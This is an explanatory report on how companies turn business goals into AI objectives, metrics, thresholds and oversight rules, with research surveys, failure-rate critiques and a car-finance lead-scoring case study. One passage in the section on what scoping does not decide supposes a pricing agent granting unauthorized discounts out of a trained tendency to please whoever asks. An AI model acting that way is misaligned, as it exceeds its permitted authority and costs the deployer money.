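# How the scoping of enterprise use cases decides what deployed AI systems are told to optimize

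## From a business goal to an instruction an AI system can follow

Scoping means deciding, before and during a project, what an AI system is for, what it will do and how people will judge it. Companies and public agencies do this whenever they build or buy a system, even if nobody there calls it scoping. They start from a business goal, which is what the organization wants, in its own words, before anyone has made it measurable. Examples are "better sales leads" and "cheaper customer service". Software cannot act on phrases like these, so somebody has to replace them with an objective, an explicit quantity or instruction that a system can pursue.

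The form of the objective depends on the kind of system. A predictive model learns from past records to estimate an outcome in new cases, such as whether a borrower will repay. Its objective is a target variable, the recorded outcome it learns to predict. A language model learns from a very large body of text to produce text, and the organization that deploys it, the deployer, directs it in words. The deployer's standing instructions, which the model receives before any user message, are called the system prompt. Engineers call a language model an agent when it can also choose and carry out actions through other software, such as issuing a refund.

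*CRISP-DM 1.0*, a guide to data-mining projects from 2000, already distinguished business goals from technical ones. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues, 2026) still describes the guide's process as the most widely adopted of its kind. In the guide's example, the business goal is to increase catalog sales to existing customers. The technical goal is to predict how many widgets a customer will buy, given three years of purchases, some demographic facts and the price. A company could make that prediction perfectly without increasing its sales. The guide warns that analysts who skip the business side may go to great effort to produce "the right answers to the wrong questions".

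### One item, three prices

ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* describes an example from a 2024 interview study by the research institute RAND. Business leaders ask for an algorithm to set "the price" of a product. They need the price that earns the most profit, but a data science team without that context may build one that maximizes the number of items sold.

A hypothetical example shows how much the difference matters. A shop sells an item that costs it $8 and can choose among three prices.

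| Price | Units sold per week | Revenue | Margin per unit | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1,000 | $10,000 | $2 | $2,000 |
| $12 | 700 | $8,400 | $4 | $2,800 |
| $14 | 400 | $5,600 | $6 | $2,400 |

A system that maximizes units sold picks $10. A system that maximizes total margin picks $12 and earns the shop $800 more a week. "Margin" is also ambiguous, because a team that takes it to mean margin on each sale will build a system that picks $14. All three systems calculate correctly. A shop that wants to clear its stock or win new customers might still prefer $10, so choosing among the columns requires knowing the shop's goal.

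### The links between goal and oversight

Turning the goal into a working system takes several decisions, usually made by different people and recorded in different documents. Two of the documents are used in purchasing. In a request for proposals (RFP), a buyer states its needs and invites vendors to bid. The statement of work is the part of the contract that lists what the vendor must deliver, when, and for what payment. The table shows a typical arrangement, using the shop's choices as the example.

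| Link | The shop's version | Who usually decides | Where they write it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business goal | Earn more from this item | Executives, heads of business units | Workshop notes, RFP |
| Task | Recommend a price each week | Project lead, analysts, vendor's consultants | RFP, project plan |
| Objective | Highest forecast total margin | Data scientists, or whoever writes the prompt | Model documentation, system prompt |
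| Success metric | Total margin, compared with branches that keep the old price | Data scientists and the business sponsor | Model documentation, evaluation plan |
| Decision threshold | Change the price only for a forecast gain of $300 a week or more | Data scientists, sometimes operations managers | Model documentation, software settings |
| Acceptance criterion | 10% more total margin in an eight-week trial | Buyer's procurement staff and lawyers, with the vendor | Statement of work |
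| Oversight provision | A manager approves any price rise above 15% | Operations and compliance managers | Monitoring plan, staff procedures, system prompt |

Real projects are less orderly. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) reports an early 2022 survey of 188 practitioners. Asked who handles requirements, 56% named the project lead and 55% named data scientists, against 30% for business analysts and 11% for specialist requirements engineers. The most common place to record requirements was a notebook, the working file in which data scientists mix code and comments (37%), and 17% said that nobody documented them. Data scientists were the largest group in this convenience sample, which may inflate the share who named them. Still, a business sponsor is unlikely to open a notebook, so the only person able to recognize a wrong definition of success there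 can easily miss it.

Choosing a task to serve a business goal already rules out alternatives. Trabelsi and colleagues list four tasks that could serve the goal of reducing customer churn, the loss of customers to competitors. A team could predict who will leave, which requires records of past departures, or when they will leave, which requires dated histories. It could sort customers into segments without such records, though less precisely. Or it could recommend actions to keep customers, which requires feedback on the results of earlier actions. Each task leads to a different product, and a manager who approves "an AI churn project" has not chosen among them.

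Once the task is fixed, the available data strongly influence the objective. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they mostly made do with the records they had, revising the target variable as problems turned up. One set out to predict complications of diabetes through heart disease, but switched to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict and kidney function was closely related to the available measurements. What the model could predict therefore helped decide its purpose, though the project was a demonstration of a method and the data scientist said the standard would be stricter in a clinic.

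When the system is a language model, much depends on how the instruction is worded. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of 355 papers, describes a company chatbot for personnel questions. Its designers interviewed six employees, heard worries about unreliable answers, and wrote two requirements in response: the chatbot must cite a source that the employee can check, and it must decline to answer when it finds no support. A tester can check both requirements, unlike "be reliable," which would only have copied the business goal into the prompt.

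A success metric is the number a buyer or vendor uses to judge whether the system works, and it may differ from the objective. *CRISP-DM 1.0* separates business success criteria from technical ones and has the project team name the person who will judge any subjective criterion. In practice, teams tend to hold more firmly to the technical criterion. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues would not proceed with a model that scored below 0.7 on a standard accuracy measure, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The interviewees had no comparable cutoff for validity, meaning whether the target variable captured what they cared about, and they were often willing to compromise on it.

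The decision threshold turns a prediction into an action. Suppose a phone company can send a $10 offer that always keeps a customer who would otherwise leave, and that keeping that customer is worth $90 after the cost of the offer. If the model puts the chance of leaving at *p*, sending the offer wastes 10 × (1 − *p*) dollars on average, and not sending it loses 90 × *p*. These are equal at *p* = 0.1, so the company should send the offer to everyone above 10%. A data scientist who instead picks the threshold that classifies the most customers correctly will end up near 50%, and customers between the two thresholds will get no offer. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* makes the same point about medicine, where developers often set thresholds ad hoc. Maximizing correct classifications amounts to assuming that a false alarm is as harmful as a missed case, and this judgment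 about patients or customers can enter a project as a software setting.

An acceptance criterion is a condition that the system must meet before the buyer pays for it or puts it into use. It gives the buyer leverage, but Trabelsi and colleagues reviewed eighteen published methods and found that they often list metrics without a threshold or an acceptance criterion that reflects the business goal. For example, a contract might require the vendor to report forecast accuracy without making payment depend on a business result, such as a 10% rise in total margin during the trial.

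The last link, the oversight provision, is a written rule on who reviews the system's outputs, and with what powers, time and information. For agents, developers can build part of this rule into the software. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes one design for handling staff bonuses. The agent must have the employee, the amount and the justification before it submits a request. It asks for anything missing, and if its authority is unclear, it stops for a person's approval. The software enforces these conditions, but the deployer still has to decide which actions need approval. Many organizations do not monitor even simpler systems. Practitioners in the 2022 survey reported that fewer than 40% of their production models had any monitoring.

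### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Most business goals contain something that nobody can measure directly, so the objective relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants to hire "good" salespeople. Personable applicants would be ideal, but personableness is hard to define and sales figures are easy to collect, so the employer defines a good employee as one with high predicted sales. Passi and Barocas call this kind of step a negotiated translation because it depends on the discretion of the people involved and on the data and methods they have. One proxy can also stand in for another, as happened at the car-finance company Passi and Barocas studied.

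A proxy can mislead even when no one is optimizing for it. The better-known problem arises when people or systems do optimize for it, and is called Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If the shop uses units sold as a proxy for profit, the proxy looks excellent at first, because cutting the price from $14 to $12 raises units from 400 to 700 and total margin from $2,400 to $2,800. But cutting the price again to $10 raises units to 1,000 and lowers the margin to $2,000. If the shop could sell 1,500 units at $7, a system that maximizes units would choose that price and lose $1,500 a week.

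El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, state this mathematically. They write the true goal as *G* = *M* + ξ, where *M* is the measure and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. They then consider only cases where *M* exceeds some level *m*, and keep raising *m*. In the weak form of the law, pushing the measure higher eventually stops helping the goal. In the strong form it harms the goal, as at $7. Which form applies depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. The more common they are, the more likely it is that an extreme score reflects the discrepancy instead of the goal. The law describes a tendency, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also classifies a case with no Goodhart effect, where the measure stays informative under pressure and the goal rises to its maximum.

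There is more than one route to failure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant with four of them, and the sales-figures proxy can illustrate each:

- Regressional: the top seller is partly just lucky, so choosing the highest figure also selects for luck.
- Extremal: figures track quality in the normal range, but the most extreme ones come from pressuring customers who then never return.
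- Causal: a richer sales territory raises an employee's figures without making the employee any better.
- Adversarial: staff who know the measure book sales that they expect customers to cancel.

### Three kinds of specification error

A specification error is a gap between a business goal and the objective, metric or oversight provision people wrote down for it. The kinds of error differ in who could have caught them.

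If the shop's system maximizes units, its objective is wrong, and better data and a better model will only lead it to $10 more reliably. Testing may not expose the error, because the test usually relies on the same proxy. Passi and Barocas discuss police software that uses arrests as a proxy for crime. Developers both train and test such a model on arrest records, so a high score shows that it predicts arrests but doesn't reveal any bias in who gets arrested. To find a wrong objective, somebody has to compare the definition with the goal or measure the goal in some other way.

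A right objective can still come with a wrong metric or threshold. Suppose the system maximizes total margin and raises the price from $10 to $12, but head office judges the trial by units sold. Unit sales fall by 30%, so head office cancels the system even though total margin rose by 40%. Or suppose a cautious analyst sets the threshold for changing a price at a gain of $1,000 a week. The best available gain is $800, so the price never changes. Guerdan and colleagues heard of a real case from the director of a team that built an essay-scoring tool with a six-point scale. The goal of scoring essays was sound, and the team adopted the field's most prominent metric for agreement with human graders, but the model that did best on it almost never awarded a six. Some students submitted 30 to 60 attempts in pursuit of a perfect score. Once people looked at what the tool did, the flaw was clear,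 and the team changed to a metric that left some chance of a six.

Even when a system's objective is good, its oversight rule may be unworkable. If the shop's owner requires a manager to approve every price change across 3,000 items but allows two hours a week for it, the manager has 2.4 seconds per item. The rule also fails if the manager sees the new price but not the cost, or can comment on a change but not block it. The reviewer may be at fault if a diligent reviewer could have caught the problem with the time, information and powers the rule provided. Otherwise, the fault lies in the scoping.

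### What scoping does not decide

A deployer that builds on a general-purpose language model adds its system prompt to a model that the developer has already trained to behave in certain ways. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains which of those behaviors business customers and users can change. Hard rules, mostly prohibitions meant to prevent serious harm or lawbreaking, apply whatever a customer or user writes. Defaults apply until someone changes them. Tone can shift with the context of a conversation, but truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit instruction. If a deployer's prompt leaves out a point, the developer's default applies, usually without the deployer having discussed it.

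The developer's description of a model is an imperfect guide to how the deployed model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" its specification. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can't cover every situation that users create. This makes it harder to assign blame when something goes wrong. If the shop replaced its pricing model with an agent that began granting unauthorized discounts, the cause might be a vague line in the prompt or a habit from training, such as a tendency to please whoever is asking. Running the same prompt on another developer's model, or a stricter prompt on the same model, would help distinguish the two.

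## What research on requirements finds about this step

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that studies how people gather, write down, check and change what a system must do. Its researchers have examined the step from business goal to machine-learning task mainly by reading published methods and questioning practitioners. Neither approach follows a project to its outcome, so the results are better evidence that guidance is missing than of how its absence affects projects.

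### Published methods leave the choice of task to intuition

Trabelsi and colleagues started with 129 articles and selected 18 approaches for turning a business need into a machine-learning specification. Five extend requirements engineering to AI, three start from data requirements, eight are project-management processes such as CRISP-DM, and two automate later technical work. The researchers rated each approach's guidance at seven stages as strong, partial or minimal.

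| Stage | What the team settles | Approaches with strong guidance (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | Goals, stakeholders, gaps in performance | 5 |
| Decision or question | What the system should help someone decide | 2 |
| Machine-learning task | The type of learning and the type of task | 0 |
| Data requirements | What data the team needs, and of what quality | 5 |
| Constraints | Explainability, fairness, legal limits | 1 |
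| Evaluation criteria | Metrics and thresholds that fit the goal | 2 |
| Deployment | Monitoring and maintenance | 3 |

Fifteen of the 18 approaches list a task or an algorithm among their outputs. None explains systematically how to derive the task from the business question, and only four help with part of that step. AI Use Cases, a method from 2020, matches a business need to an ability such as "prediction" but doesn't specify what to predict or what kind of model to use. SmartML chooses an algorithm automatically, but only after someone has decided that the problem is classification (sorting cases into categories). BDDS and GR4ML help a team find a good question but don't help turn it into a task.

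These ratings involve judgment. A second author independently rated six of the approaches and agreed closely with the first, and perfectly on the choice of task. Still, the zero in the table depends on a strict reading of the criteria. Under the abbreviated criteria that the researchers published, guidance on selecting an algorithm is enough for a strong rating at this stage, and SmartML offers that. The researchers rated it partial because it cannot tell whether classification is the right task. Their reason is sensible, and a looser reading would probably raise the count only to one or two.

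Trabelsi and colleagues call the missing step the Analytics Translation Problem. A team starts with objectives, constraints, available data and users' requirements, and must turn them into a learning paradigm (for example, learning from labeled examples), a task type, limits on which algorithms are acceptable, and evaluation criteria. Existing methods describe both sets of items, but none provides a function that maps the first to the second. No such function could give a single answer, because one business problem can have several valid formulations, as in the churn example.

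The review's five recommendations describe a process of generating and eliminating candidates. A team would write down several formulations of the same problem and compare them. Rules would link the wording of a question to a type of task. For example, "When will event Z occur?" points to forecasting or to survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event, but neither is possible without dated records. The team would use constraints such as response time to eliminate unsuitable algorithms before choosing one. For each remaining candidate, it would record how much of the business goal it expects that candidate to achieve. If the team found certain problems in the data, such as too few labeled examples, it would return to a specific earlier decision. The researchers offer this as an agenda and have not yet tested it on real projects.

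One of their illustrations, which they say needs calibration, shows how easily a team can go wrong when translating a business goal into technical targets. The goal is to cut fraud losses by 20%. The team expects to catch 80% of fraudulent transactions with 5% false positives, and it sets a target of at least 85% precision, the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent. Suppose "5%" means that the system flags one in twenty legitimate transactions, and that 1% of transactions are fraudulent. Out of 10,000 transactions, the system would catch 80 of the 100 frauds and also flag 495 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, for a precision of 14%. It would reach 85% precision only if at least about a quarter of all transactions were fraudulent. A manager who approved these numbers could therefore buy a system that catches as much fraud as expected, with no more false positives than expected, and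 still fails its acceptance test on precision.

### What practitioners find difficult

Customers are poorly placed to notice a mismatch like this. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry. One said that customers do not understand the performance measures, and that most people don't realize precision depends on how common the target is. If women between 20 and 40 make up 15% of a population, a model that finds them with 60% precision does four times better than chance, though 60% may sound mediocre to a customer. Conversely, another interviewee noted that if 10% of the entries in a dataset are errors, a program that never reports an error is 90% accurate but useless.

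The same study contains an example of a bad proxy in training data. A data scientist described records that a client's staff had entered to satisfy the company's incentive system. The records were also used to monitor the staff. Models trained on them did well in development but produced useless results in operation, because the records did not reflect what had happened. A technical test can miss this problem when the test data comes from the same staff, as it did here. Four interviews are too few to show how common the problem is.

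Vogelsang and Borg also quote Ishikawa and Yoshioka's earlier questionnaire survey of engineers, which points to a difficulty with acceptance criteria. In conventional software projects, buyer and developer agree on requirements at the start and inspect the product at the end. With machine learning, nobody can say in advance what accuracy the data will allow. Buyers who set an accuracy target before anyone has explored the data are therefore guessing, but they lose leverage if they wait.

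The largest body of evidence on daily practice is an early 2022 survey of 188 practitioners in 25 countries, only two of whom called themselves requirements engineers. It found that project leads and data scientists handled most requirements. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the survey's questions on requirements in detail. Respondents gathered requirements most often through interviews (56%), followed by prototypes (44%), scenarios (43%), workshops (43%) and observation (37%). They rated understanding the problem and its requirements as the most important and most complex of seven project stages.

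When asked which requirements activities were most difficult, 67% of respondents chose managing customers' expectations and 57% chose aligning requirements with data. Selecting metrics came fifth, at 34%. The ranking reflects what respondents found hard, which may differ from where they made mistakes, since a team that adopts its field's usual metric without discussion will not remember the choice as difficult.

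Respondents also described problems in their own words. Across 262 answers, they most often mentioned trouble understanding the business problem and unclear goals or requirements. Alves and colleagues point out that conventional software projects have much the same problems.

The percentages are less exact than their published confidence intervals suggest. Those intervals are only about half a percentage point wide because they measure the precision of an average over 1,000 random resamples of the answers. With about 170 people answering each question, the ordinary margin of error would be around seven points either way. That figure assumes a random sample, but the researchers recruited through partner companies and social media.

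*Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil* (Alves, Villamizar and colleagues, 2024) reports separately on the 72 respondents who worked in Brazil. They are also among the 188, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. A more useful comparison is between Brazil and the respondents left after subtracting those 72. In Brazil, 61% said data scientists handled requirements and 50% said project leads did. Among the remaining respondents, 50% named data scientists and 61% named project leads.

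The prominence of notebooks is also largely due to Brazil, where nearly half of respondents recorded requirements in them, compared with about 31% elsewhere. Outside Brazil, user stories (short descriptions of what a user wants to do) were more common, at 40%, and so were plain lists of requirements, at 37%. A business sponsor can read both, so the business side may have a better chance of spotting a wrong objective than you would expect from the overall figures.

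### Customer churn in CRISP-DM and GR4ML

CRISP-DM divides a data mining project into six phases, beginning with "business understanding". In this phase, a phone company that wants to lose fewer customers might pair that goal with a technical one, such as predicting which customers will cancel within 60 days. But CRISP-DM does not help the company choose this technical goal over the alternatives.

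CRISP-DM lets a team return to an earlier phase, and its diagram has arrows showing this, but according to Trabelsi and colleagues, it does not specify which findings should make a team go back. They rate the guide as minimal on both formulating the question and choosing the task. They cite two later surveys of such methods for this rating, not the guide itself, so they may have missed some of its detail. But later versions have the same gap. A review of 17 adaptations found none that reworked the business understanding phase to help a team derive the task.

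GR4ML, which Nalchigar, Yu and Keshavjee presented in a 2021 case report from healthcare, goes further. It belongs to a tradition called goal modeling, in which analysts draw an organization's goals as a diagram and break them into smaller ones. GR4ML has three connected views, one for the business, one for the design of the analysis and one for preparing the data. The link between them is an "insight", the output of a model that answers a business question. For the phone company, the result might look like this:

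| Part of GR4ML | The phone company's version |
|---|---|
| Business view: strategic goal | Reduce monthly churn from 2% to 1.5% |
| Business view: decision goal | Choose which customers receive a $10 offer |
| Business view: question goal | Which customers will leave in the next 60 days? |
| Insight | A monthly list of customers with their estimated chance of leaving |
| Analytics design view | Classification, with candidate algorithms and accuracy measures |
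| Data preparation view | Billing, usage and complaint records, joined to past cancellations |

The decision goal is the most useful addition because it requires the company to say what it will do with the prediction, which can expose a problem with the question. Suppose customers who are moving out of the coverage area have a 60% chance of leaving, and the offer lowers it to 58%. Customers who are unhappy about the price have a 20% chance of leaving, and the offer lowers it to 8%. A model that answers the question in the table ranks the movers first, even though 100 offers would keep only about two of them, compared with about twelve of the customers who are unhappy about the price.

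A better question would be "Which customers will stay because of the offer?" It needs different data, namely records of earlier offers and of similar customers who received none. The company could put either question in the diagram and connect it to the strategic goal and a set of records. GR4ML has no way to rank the questions or check them against business value, and Trabelsi and colleagues note that the questions can remain vague.

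GR4ML also gives no rule for moving from the question to the analytics design view, where somebody has to write "classification." Practitioners in the healthcare trial likewise had to choose the type of learning by intuition. The diagram does provide a written question that a manager in charge of customer retention could read and challenge before anyone trains a model.

### What a newer discovery framework adds

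Some recent work looks at the period before a team has chosen a problem. *DIP-AI* (Martins, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) presents a form with 28 fields that draws on international software standards and on design thinking, a structured approach to ill-defined problems. Its main contribution is to specify who answers which questions. A business owner describes the organization and its difficulties. A domain expert then joins to describe its processes and rank its problems by gravity, urgency and trend, meaning whether they are getting worse. After the ranking, a data scientist identifies which of the problems involve data and judges whether AI could help with them. A phone company using the form might find that slow repairs drive away more customers than prices do, and therefore decide not to build a churn model.

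The researchers tried the form in early 2025 with ten students, two of them doctoral, who were working on a project for a Brazilian security technology company. During the trial, the students, the company and the university's innovation unit changed the project's objective because of doubts about its feasibility, and the students filled in the form again. They later delivered a working WhatsApp assistant that identifies potentially unsafe situations.

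Most students rated the form as useful, but four found it mentally demanding. One said that some fields would have been confusing without the researcher there to explain them. The trial cannot show how much the form contributed, because it covered a single project with no comparison group and the form's designers were on site. One student also asked for a field stating whether the problem was classification, regression (predicting a number) or something else. Although the form was designed for discovering problems, it had no explicit place for this choice, which Trabelsi and colleagues found missing elsewhere.

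### Where the failure rates come from

Articles on scoping often open with a failure rate, most commonly that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other information technology projects. RAND took this figure from earlier research and did not measure it itself, as ITPro correctly reported. TechSpot attributed it to a new RAND report, and Tom's Hardware used it in the headline *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail*. Trabelsi and colleagues cite RAND for the comparison with conventional projects, which makes a secondhand estimate look like a research finding.

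Similar figures were already in circulation. Kahn (2022), in *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, mentioned unnamed recent surveys in which business leaders put the failure rate at 83% to 92%. The Brazilian paper by Alves and colleagues repeats the claim that 87% of machine-learning projects never reach production, crediting a Gartner article on technology trends. But a project that never reaches production has not necessarily failed, because a team that drops a weak idea after a cheap trial has scoped well. A strict count might even list the DIP-AI project's original objective as abandoned.

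Later writing has credited RAND with claims that its study could not support. Clawdbytes (2026) applies the 80% to projects that companies funded in 2025, although RAND published its report in 2024. It also attributes to RAND a figure of 73% for projects that lacked clear success metrics, which would be important evidence about scoping if it were real. RAND's study could not have produced that percentage, because it interviewed people about why projects fail and did not sample projects.

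Estrada (2025) wrote in Fortune that about 5% of companies' generative AI pilots achieve rapid revenue growth and that the vast majority stall. Other outlets repeated this as a 95% failure rate. The source was *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from an MIT project called NANDA. Fortune described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but the report, which calls its findings preliminary, lists interviews with 52 organizations, responses from 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives.

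In a February 2026 critique, the podcast host Robert Wiblin showed that the 95% includes companies that never ran a pilot. Of the organizations in the report, 60% had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had deployed one successfully, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The definition of success was also strict, requiring a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months. Wiblin adds that all four authors were developing or selling AI agent technology of the kind the report recommends, and that the report did not disclose this as a conflict of interest.

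Wiblin's corrected figure is no more reliable than the original. If the original 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin infers, it represents about three organizations, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%. The corrected figure, a quarter of those with pilots, is about three out of ten, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%. We can also learn little about objectives from either figure. According to Wiblin, the report found that the main obstacle between pilot and deployment was unwillingness to adopt new tools.

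### Whom engineers blame

For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, RAND researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers with at least five years' experience about why AI projects fail. Some worked in universities, and RAND analyzed their answers separately, so fewer than 65 were describing business projects. RAND traced failures in industry to leaders, technical staff, poor data, underinvestment in infrastructure, and technology that was not ready for the problem.

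RAND found that AI projects most often failed because people misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem they wanted AI to solve. RAND, as quoted in IP Carrier (2024), adds that organizations too often deploy models that are optimized for the wrong metrics or don't fit the surrounding workflow. It therefore recommends that organizations make sure technical staff understand a project's purpose and commit each team to a specific problem for at least a year.

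These interviews are good evidence that experienced engineers regularly see projects with a wrong or unstable objective, but weaker evidence about who is at fault. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* notes that most of the interviewees were engineers without management roles, which may have biased the results toward blaming leaders. An engineer who receives a vague request may not see the budget fight or customer complaint behind it. An engineer who never asked what the price recommendation was for may still remember the manager as never having explained it. However, the interviewees also described failures that began with technical staff.

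Kahn's article profiles Arijit Sengupta, the chief executive of the AI software company Aible, who blames project failures on data scientists pursuing accurate models instead of profitable ones. His evidence includes a contest in which university data science students and tenth graders use 56,000 anonymized records to find the most profitable rule for discharging hospital patients. Sengupta says the tenth graders have won every time. But they use Aible's software, which searches hundreds of models for the one that best serves a business goal, while the university students choose their own tools. The contest therefore compares software as well as people, and Sengupta has a commercial interest in the result.

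RAND's engineers and Sengupta may well be describing the same event, in which a model does well on a measure the business did not need. Each side saw only part of how that measure came about. Interviewing managers and engineers from the same project would help, as would watching them work, which three researchers did for four years at a fashion company, according to Stanford HAI.

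## Defining a good sales lead: a project at a car-finance data company

Passi and Barocas had access to both sides of a project concerning "CarCorp", a subsidiary of "DataVector", a large American e-commerce and media company. DataVector had agreed to let Samir Passi study its staff while working there as a data scientist from June to November 2017. Passi conducted more than 50 interviews with data scientists, analysts, managers and executives, and took over 400 pages of notes. All names in the study are pseudonyms.

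CarCorp sells leads to car dealers. A lead is the contact and financial details of somebody who wants a car loan but has little credit history or a low credit score (between 300 and 600 on a scale that runs to 850). Most of these people submit their details online. Dealers buy leads from CarCorp because few dealers have the money or skills to collect their own.

### From keeping dealers to a score of 500

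CarCorp wanted to keep its dealers as customers. Brian, the project manager, expected them to stay if they received better leads, so the team set out to improve lead quality. Staff disagreed about what that meant. Some focused on a person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and decided to judge leads by whether the dealer would finance the purchase. Because dealers have different approval rules, the task became matching each lead to the dealer most likely to finance it.

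A model can learn this only from past approvals. CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it which people they had approved, because they gained little from reporting back. The data scientists advised the business team to invest in collecting these decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they had.

They chose credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. A dealer can get an exact score from a credit bureau during a loan application. CarCorp could not, because US law requires the person's explicit consent, and people have no reason to give it to a company that doesn't decide on loans. CarCorp did have approximate scores, either self-reported or from lending agencies, for about 100,000 leads, roughly a tenth of the total. These scores improved its predictions of which leads dealers would finance, so the business team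 asked whether machine learning could estimate scores for the rest.

The approximate scores came as ranges that differed between suppliers. One might use 476–525 and 526–575, and another 451–500 and 501–550. A model can't treat overlapping ranges as separate categories. While the data scientist, Alex, tried to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested a shortcut. Market analysis and word of mouth indicated that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. Alex could therefore merge the ranges into two classes, and CarCorp would count anyone above 500 as a good lead.

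| What the project aimed for | Why staff adopted it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep dealers as customers | It was CarCorp's business goal | |
| Improve lead quality | They expected dealers with better leads to stay | Other reasons to leave, such as price |
| Match leads to dealers who would finance them | A financed purchase brings the dealer business | Whether the dealer has the car the person wants |
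| Find leads with scores above 500 | They had few records of dealers' decisions | Differences between dealers, and everything about a person except the score |

Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The credit score stands in for the dealer's decision, which stands in for whether anyone can finance the lead, which stands in for the lead's quality.

A chain like this can fail even when each link looks strong. Suppose credit scores correlate at 0.7 with dealers' approvals, and approvals correlate at 0.7 with dealers' satisfaction. The correlation between scores and satisfaction could then be anywhere from −0.02 to 1 (0.7 × 0.7 ± (1 − 0.7²)). At the low end, satisfaction depends on the part of the approval decision that scores do not capture. A company has to compare scores with satisfaction directly to learn the actual correlation, and Passi and Barocas do not describe anyone at CarCorp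 doing so.

### The leads near the threshold

Many leads fell in the range 476–525, which included people on both sides of 500. Mistakes about these people mattered most, because CarCorp wanted to find those just above 500. Alex tried many ways to separate them from those below, but the models did at best slightly better than a coin flip. Alex also thought CarCorp knew too few facts about each person.

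The team looked for more data. Free tax statistics by zip code did not help. The credit bureau Experian sold more detailed data, but CarCorp would have had to pay for it before Alex could test whether it helped. Alex read the description online and was not convinced, and the team did not buy the data. Two months later, the project stopped for lack of progress.

*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) evidently describes the same project under different pseudonyms, since the dates and several quotations match. It adds that the data scientist eventually reached 76% accuracy by deleting every lead in the 476–525 range.

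This figure is less impressive than it sounds. Passi and Jackson use "accuracy" to mean precision. Of the leads that the model placed above 500, 76% were above it. If 70% of the remaining leads were above 500, a program that placed every lead there would have 70% precision. Deleting the borderline cases also defeated the purpose of the model. It was meant to classify people whose scores CarCorp did not know, so nobody could remove the borderline cases among them in advance.

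The business team received the results in a short slide presentation. The team's project manager felt that the data scientists were only asking, "do you like these numbers?", and the team did not like the numbers. The data scientist had used a neural network, could not explain its individual decisions, and did not think explaining them was important. The director of data science proposed a pilot to see whether lenders thought the leads had improved, which would have been the first test of the model against something close to the business goal. The business team did not trust the model enough to try it.

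### How each side explained the failure

Alex blamed the data. Ron, a business analyst, thought the business team may have expected "magic" and that the problem itself was too hard. Almost everyone who came to CarCorp had poor credit, for countless reasons CarCorp could not see, such as divorce, gambling or unstable income. Ron believed a model could distinguish a credit score of 750 from one of 450, but CarCorp needed to distinguish among low scores.

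Passi and Barocas point out that Ron, who worked on the business side, described the failure as an inability to classify credit scores. His explanation left out the difficulty of defining a good lead. A team that sees its problem this way will look for better credit data, though CarCorp might have gained more by paying dealers to share their decisions.

However, Ron had not forgotten the earlier goal, and in the same interview defined lead quality as the likelihood that a person could buy or finance a car from a particular dealer. The interview took place in November, well after the project stopped. Ron's comment about magic may have been partly politeness, since Passi belonged to the data science team. Passi and Jackson report that business staff hesitated to criticize that team in front of Passi and made remarks like "maybe the problem is on our side".

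### Who gains from each definition

Passi and Barocas argue that people keep renegotiating what a goal means as they learn what their data and methods allow. Each revision raises an ethical question because it can change who benefits, though CarCorp's staff did not explicitly discuss the ethics of their definitions.

Under the matching approach, CarCorp would send the details of somebody with a credit score of 480 to whichever dealer was most likely to lend. Under the 500 rule, it might send them to nobody, even if some dealers had financed similar people before. Matching seems fairer to borrowers in this case, but a matching model learns from dealers' past decisions and would repeat any prejudice in them, whereas the 500 rule might introduce dealers to people they had overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not say which approach is fairer, because that depends on whether one gives priority to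 access to loans or to correcting dealers' biases.

Accuracy would not settle the matter either. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) says it is common to treat one reasonable proxy as if it were the real target, and warns that a model approved this way may also strongly predict something impermissible, such as race.

Passi and Barocas also discuss a case in which the goal itself looks suspect. Some American colleges predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enroll. A college can split one needy student's $20,000 scholarship into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. If each pays the remaining $15,000 a year, the college takes in $240,000 over four years. One critic blames the college's goal, and another blames data mining for inviting such questions. Passi and Barocas think both overlook the work between setting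 the goal and mining the data, when staff decide what makes a good student and how to weigh quality, cost and diversity.

### What one halted project can support

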